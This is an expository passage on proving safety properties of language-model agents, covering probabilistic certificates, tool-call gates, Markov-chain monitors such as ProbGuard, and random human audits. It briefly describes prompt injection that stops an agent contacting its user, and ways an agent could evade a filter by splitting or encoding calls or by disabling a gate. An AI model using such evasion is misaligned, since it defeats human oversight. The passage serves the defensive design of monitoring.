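Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) add memory to the state in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Each token has a non-negative safety cost, and the total discounted cost of a response must stay within a budget. They add a variable z for the remaining budget, which becomes (z − cost)/γ after each token, where γ is the discount factor. This turns the limit on the whole response into a condition on the current state, that z is not negative.

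One could in principle add the weights to the state, but a model with a billion 16-bit weights has about 10^(4.8 billion) possible settings, far too many to handle in practice. Abate and Ichtchenko assume that the chain is time-homogeneous, which is no longer true if the developer replaces the model for reasons outside the state.

V may depend on variables that the agent never observes, because V is used only in the proof. But the kernel must still describe how those variables change.

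### An environment without a transition kernel

The kernel for a cart and pole comes from physics, but there is no agreed formula for the probability that a customer replies to an email, that a website changes its layout or that another company's agent accepts an offer. Data can't fully determine these probabilities, for the reasons given in the section on unknown probabilities, and people also change their behaviour in response to the agent.

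Alternatively, we can treat the environment as an opponent in a game, as in robust Markov decision processes, and require V to meet its conditions for every reply in a permitted set. A larger set makes fewer properties provable. If the person may ignore the toy agent forever, then "if it works forever, it checks in forever" is false. If we assume instead that the person answers each request with probability at least 0.8, whatever has happened before, the property is true, but we then have to justify that lower bound.

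We can also change the property to one that the agent controls, such as "if it works forever, it *asks* for check-ins forever". The toy policy asks with probability 0.25 at each working step. A function that equals 4 while the agent works and 0 when it asks is therefore a certificate, whatever the person does.

For a language model, even this may fail, because the text it reads changes its policy. A web page can contain an instruction never to contact the user, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The proof would need the lowest probability of asking the user over all text a page might contain, and nobody knows how to compute that for a large model.

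### Labelling check-ins and labelling harm

The property "checks in infinitely often" can have a workable label. For example, C could be every step at which a log records an answer from a named person. This label is a definite function of the state, even though the person may click "approve" without reading. "Does no harm" would need a function that takes the state of the agent and its surroundings and returns whether anyone has been harmed, and nobody has such a function. If a classifier is used instead, the theorem applies only to the classifier's output.

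Ji and colleagues promise safe responses "almost surely, i.e., with a probability approaching one", but their guarantee is narrower than this suggests. Their theorem is about policies with finite expected cost in a problem where running out of budget incurs infinite cost, and the supplied cost function defines what counts as safe. The practical system replaces the infinite cost with a large finite one and searches among candidate continuations. In tests on a finite set of prompts, 91.04% of its responses were safe with one model and 100% with another, so neither result establishes safety with probability one.

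*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works with imperfect labels. A program intercepts each tool call and blocks it if the chance of violating a policy is too high. In one example, a call depends on two earlier messages, and a detector estimates that they contain confidential information with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. If each message were checked separately against a threshold of 0.5, the call would go through. But the chance that at least one message is confidential is about 0.59 if the two are independent, and 0.70 if they are never both confidential.

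The program uses an upper bound that is valid for every correlation. Computing the exact worst case requires a linear program whose size grows exponentially with the number of uncertain facts, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues solve a smaller problem whose answer is never below the exact worst case. In tests with terminal agents, they report a better balance of security and usefulness than earlier methods.

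These bounds suit short tasks. If a detector makes no mistakes on 1,000 test cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 0.3%. Without an assumption about correlations, the bounds for separate uses must be added, so after 334 uses the bound on the chance of at least one error reaches one. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers can't change the error rate. They suggest limiting the detector to trusted inputs or training it to resist manipulation, but they don't test whether either is enough.

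### Probability one when every token is possible

Suppose that every token always has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶. Then each time the agent starts writing, it produces any given 20-token output, such as a command that deletes a company's backups, with probability at least (10⁻⁶)²⁰ = 10⁻¹²⁰. The probability that this output doesn't appear in n separate attempts is at most (1 − 10⁻¹²⁰)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows.

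In an endless run with unlimited attempts, the agent therefore writes the command infinitely often with probability one, so the property "the agent never writes this command" has probability zero. The property "the agent asks for a check-in infinitely often" has probability one if some 20-token message counts as asking. Both results hold for every model with this minimum, however well or badly it behaves.

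The average wait is at most 10¹²⁰ attempts, or 2 × 10¹²¹ tokens. At a trillion tokens per second, that would take more than 10⁹¹ times the age of the universe. The true wait may be far shorter, because the bound uses only the lowest possible probability of each token. When the agent is tidying up a server, for example, the command could have a probability of one in a thousand.

The argument requires a run that never ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves that standard transformer language models finish each text with probability one, but an agent program typically calls the model again afterwards, so the run can still be endless. For a single task of a million tokens, the argument guarantees only that the command appears with probability at least about 5 × 10⁻¹¹⁶, which is too low a bound to show whether the command is likely to appear.

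By a lemma in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), an event is certain even without a constant minimum chance if its chances at successive attempts, given that it hasn't happened yet, add up to infinity. Suppose continued training keeps making the command less likely. If its chance at the n-th attempt is 1/n, it still occurs almost surely. If the chance is 1/n² from the second attempt on, the probability that it never occurs is one half, as in the example of shrinking check-in chances in the second section.

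Real computers also round very small probabilities to zero, so even "every token is possible" is an idealisation.

### Truncated sampling and external filters

Many systems exclude unlikely tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes *truncation sampling*, which gives probability zero to every token outside a chosen subset of the vocabulary. One common version keeps only the k most likely tokens.

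Truncation can make the delete command impossible in some contexts, but it can also make a request for a check-in impossible. It can also remove the token that ends a text. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) cites a finding that truncation can give endless texts a positive probability.

With truncation, the verdict depends on the weights, so it would be informative about the model, but it is much harder to obtain. A safety proof must show that in every context the agent can reach, truncation excludes at least one token of the command. If a web page contains an instruction to repeat the command, each of its tokens may become the most likely next token, so the proof also needs an assumption about what the agent will read.

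An external filter makes the proof simpler. If a separate program checks every tool call and blocks the delete command, the command runs with probability zero. The states in which it hasn't run form the supporting invariant, and the proof doesn't depend on the model's behavior.

But the agent could put the same operation in a script, encode it or split it into several calls that each look harmless. If every token is possible, so is every sequence of calls that the filter permits. A safety property then holds almost surely only if no permitted sequence, combined with replies that the environment can give, violates it. The model's probabilities therefore don't matter, and the proof has to treat the model as an adversary. This is usually easier to prove when the filter allows only a short list of calls than when it blocks a list of forbidden ones.

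### Small Markov chains fitted to agent traces

Several groups have avoided the huge state space by fitting a small chain to records of what an agent did. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor that predicts safety violations in this way:

1. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state.
2. The program counts transitions in recorded runs and estimates their probabilities.
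3. During a new run, the model checker PRISM computes the chance of staying safe from the current state.
4. If this chance is below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

They tested it on a simulated household robot controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
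| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

At the strictest setting, about 87% of runs ended neither unsafe nor complete. Warnings preserved most of the completed tasks and prevented about two thirds of the unsafe runs. These results are useful, but they are empirical and do not follow from a proof.

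Wang and Wei give a theorem on how many runs the fitted chain needs. It requires between 530 and 100,000 runs in the household tasks for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, but the experiments used 30 per task.

With so little data, the estimation method matters. The program adds one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. If it has recorded 30 moves from a state with four possible successors, an unrecorded successor gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. Transitions that the experts rule out get exactly zero. The result of the graph test on the fitted chain therefore depends on which transitions the experts consider possible, not on the data.

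More data wouldn't correct a poor choice of states. Suppose one in ten of the toy agent's runs begins with an instruction never to contact anyone, but the fitted chain has only the states W and C. The other runs contain many moves from W to C, so the fitted chain checks in infinitely often with probability one, while the real agent does so in only 90% of runs. Wang and Wei name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their method and say that their theorem doesn't cover errors from an inadequate set of states.

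*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes tests for this assumption. Its software groups an agent's steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry", fits a chain, and compares it with a chain whose transitions also depend on the previous state. It separately compares predicted and observed times to success. On 15 sets of artificial traces with two-step memory, comparing the chains detected the memory every time, and comparing success times never did. Neither test is designed to detect the effect of an instruction that the agent read a thousand steps earlier.

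In a further test on seven sets of artificial traces, all generated by a true Markov chain, the fitted chains predicted the chance of success by any given step to within 0.053. This shows that the software can recover a chain where one exists, but not whether real agents behave like one. The paper leaves raw traces from standard agent benchmarks for future work.

Related projects vary the method. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to choose the abstract states before learning a probabilistic automaton from traces. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies PRISM to a chain that represents a language model's text output. The field is still small. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, an August 2026 survey, found that ProbGuard was the only study in its collection to treat agent safety probabilistically. Outside that collection, the survey mentions AgentGuard, which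 learns a decision process while the agent runs.

Supermartingale certificates would add little to any of these methods. The fitted chains are finite and small, so standard algorithms already compute exact answers for them. The methods lack a proof that these answers carry over to the agent.

### The debate over guaranteed safety

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues argue that proofs of this kind should become a main way of making powerful AI safe. Their approach has three parts: a *world model* that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines acceptable effects, and a *verifier* that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. For a Streett certificate, the world model corresponds to the transition kernel, the specification to the pairs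 (A, B), and the proof to V and its invariant.

As in the learner–verifier loop, the main advantage is that people need to trust only the program that checks the proof, not the system that found it. Testing can't give the same assurance, because an AI system may behave differently in situations the tests didn't include.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a symbolic model and not to the world. Dickson argued that for the most worrying threats, such as those involving biology, no one can build an accurate enough model or measure the starting conditions well enough to use it.

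Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal already contains a partial reply. A world model can allow a range of outcomes where knowledge is missing, and the proof can bound the probability of harm instead of giving certainty.

This reply works if the range is wide enough to include reality and narrow enough to leave something provable. An engineer may manage both for a machine with a few sensors and known physical limits. For an agent on the open internet, a range that covers every possible web page and human reply produces the game described above, in which few interesting properties hold. Dickson's objection therefore seems right for such an agent as a whole, though not for every part of it.

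The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, supports research in this direction through its Safeguarded AI programme. Abate and Ichtchenko acknowledge its support for their 2026 paper on complete certificates. That paper strengthens the verifier part of the proposal but, like Abate and colleagues' work on value functions, takes the kernel and the labelling function as given.

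### Proofs about the program around the model

In a language-model agent, ordinary software decides when to call the model, which tool calls to carry out and when to stop. This software has a small state and explicit rules, so a certificate can cover it even if the model remains a black box.

A simple example is the retry loop in *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025), where a language model must get a program through four stages of formal verification. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the model retries until it succeeds. The number of remaining stages divided by δ is a ranking supermartingale, because it falls by 1 on average at every attempt. The loop therefore finishes almost surely, after an average of 4/δ attempts, or eight when δ = 0.5.

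The result requires a positive δ that applies at every attempt, whatever happened before. If one task in ten is impossible for the model, the loop never finishes on those tasks. If the model gives every token a nonzero probability and a correct 20-token answer exists, δ is positive, but it could be as small as 10⁻¹²⁰. In 90,000 trials by Dantas and colleagues, every run finished and the averages matched 4/δ. These trials confirm only the arithmetic, because they drew their waiting times from the distribution the theorem assumes and didn't involve a language model.

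A limit on the number of attempts removes the need for δ. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves that its loop, in which a model revises a draft, always stops within a fixed number of rounds. The certificate is the number of rounds left. The paper only conjectures a stronger claim, that successive drafts differ less and less on average, which depends on the model's behaviour.

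A scheduler can do the same for check-ins. Suppose the scheduler lets the agent work for at most 100 steps, then pauses it until a person answers. Let V be the number of working steps left before the pause, and zero while the agent waits or checks in. V falls by 1 at each working step, stays at zero during the wait and may rise to 100 after a check-in. V is therefore a Streett certificate for the pair ({W}, {C}), and proving this requires no probabilities for how the model or the person behaves.

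If the person never answers, the agent waits forever. The property still holds, because the agent works for only finitely many steps. The scheduler thus makes the agent stop working rather than continue without oversight, which is often the better way to fail.

That proof involves no chance, so it doesn't need a supermartingale, but a proof about random audits does. Suppose a permission gate sends each tool call to a human reviewer with probability 0.05, using a random number that the agent can't predict or influence. Let A be the states in which the agent has just submitted a harmful call, and B the states in which the reviewer has just received one. Let V be 0 in B and 20 everywhere else. From a state in A, the expected next value of V is 0.95 × 20 = 19, which is a decrease of 1. In all other states outside B, V is already at its maximum of 20, so it can't rise.

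If the agent submits infinitely many harmful calls, the reviewer therefore almost surely receives infinitely many of them. On average, the agent submits at most 20 harmful calls before the reviewer receives the first. Both results hold for every model and environment, even if the agent changes its behaviour over time, because the only probability used in the proof is the gate's.

It is also true for any definition of "harmful" that depends only on the call and what came before it. Nobody has to write the definition down, but the reviewer has to recognise a harmful call after receiving it. By then, up to 19 other harmful calls may on average have gone through. If a single harmful call would be a disaster, the gate has to send every call of that type for review.

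These proofs assume that the agent can't get around the software. Solko-Breslin and colleagues explicitly assume that an attacker can't bypass their gate, disable it or modify its policy. An agent with a command line and enough permissions may be able to do all three. The scheduler and the gate should therefore run where the agent has no write access, and every tool call has to pass through them. Those are safety properties of ordinary software, and engineers can check them without modelling the language model.
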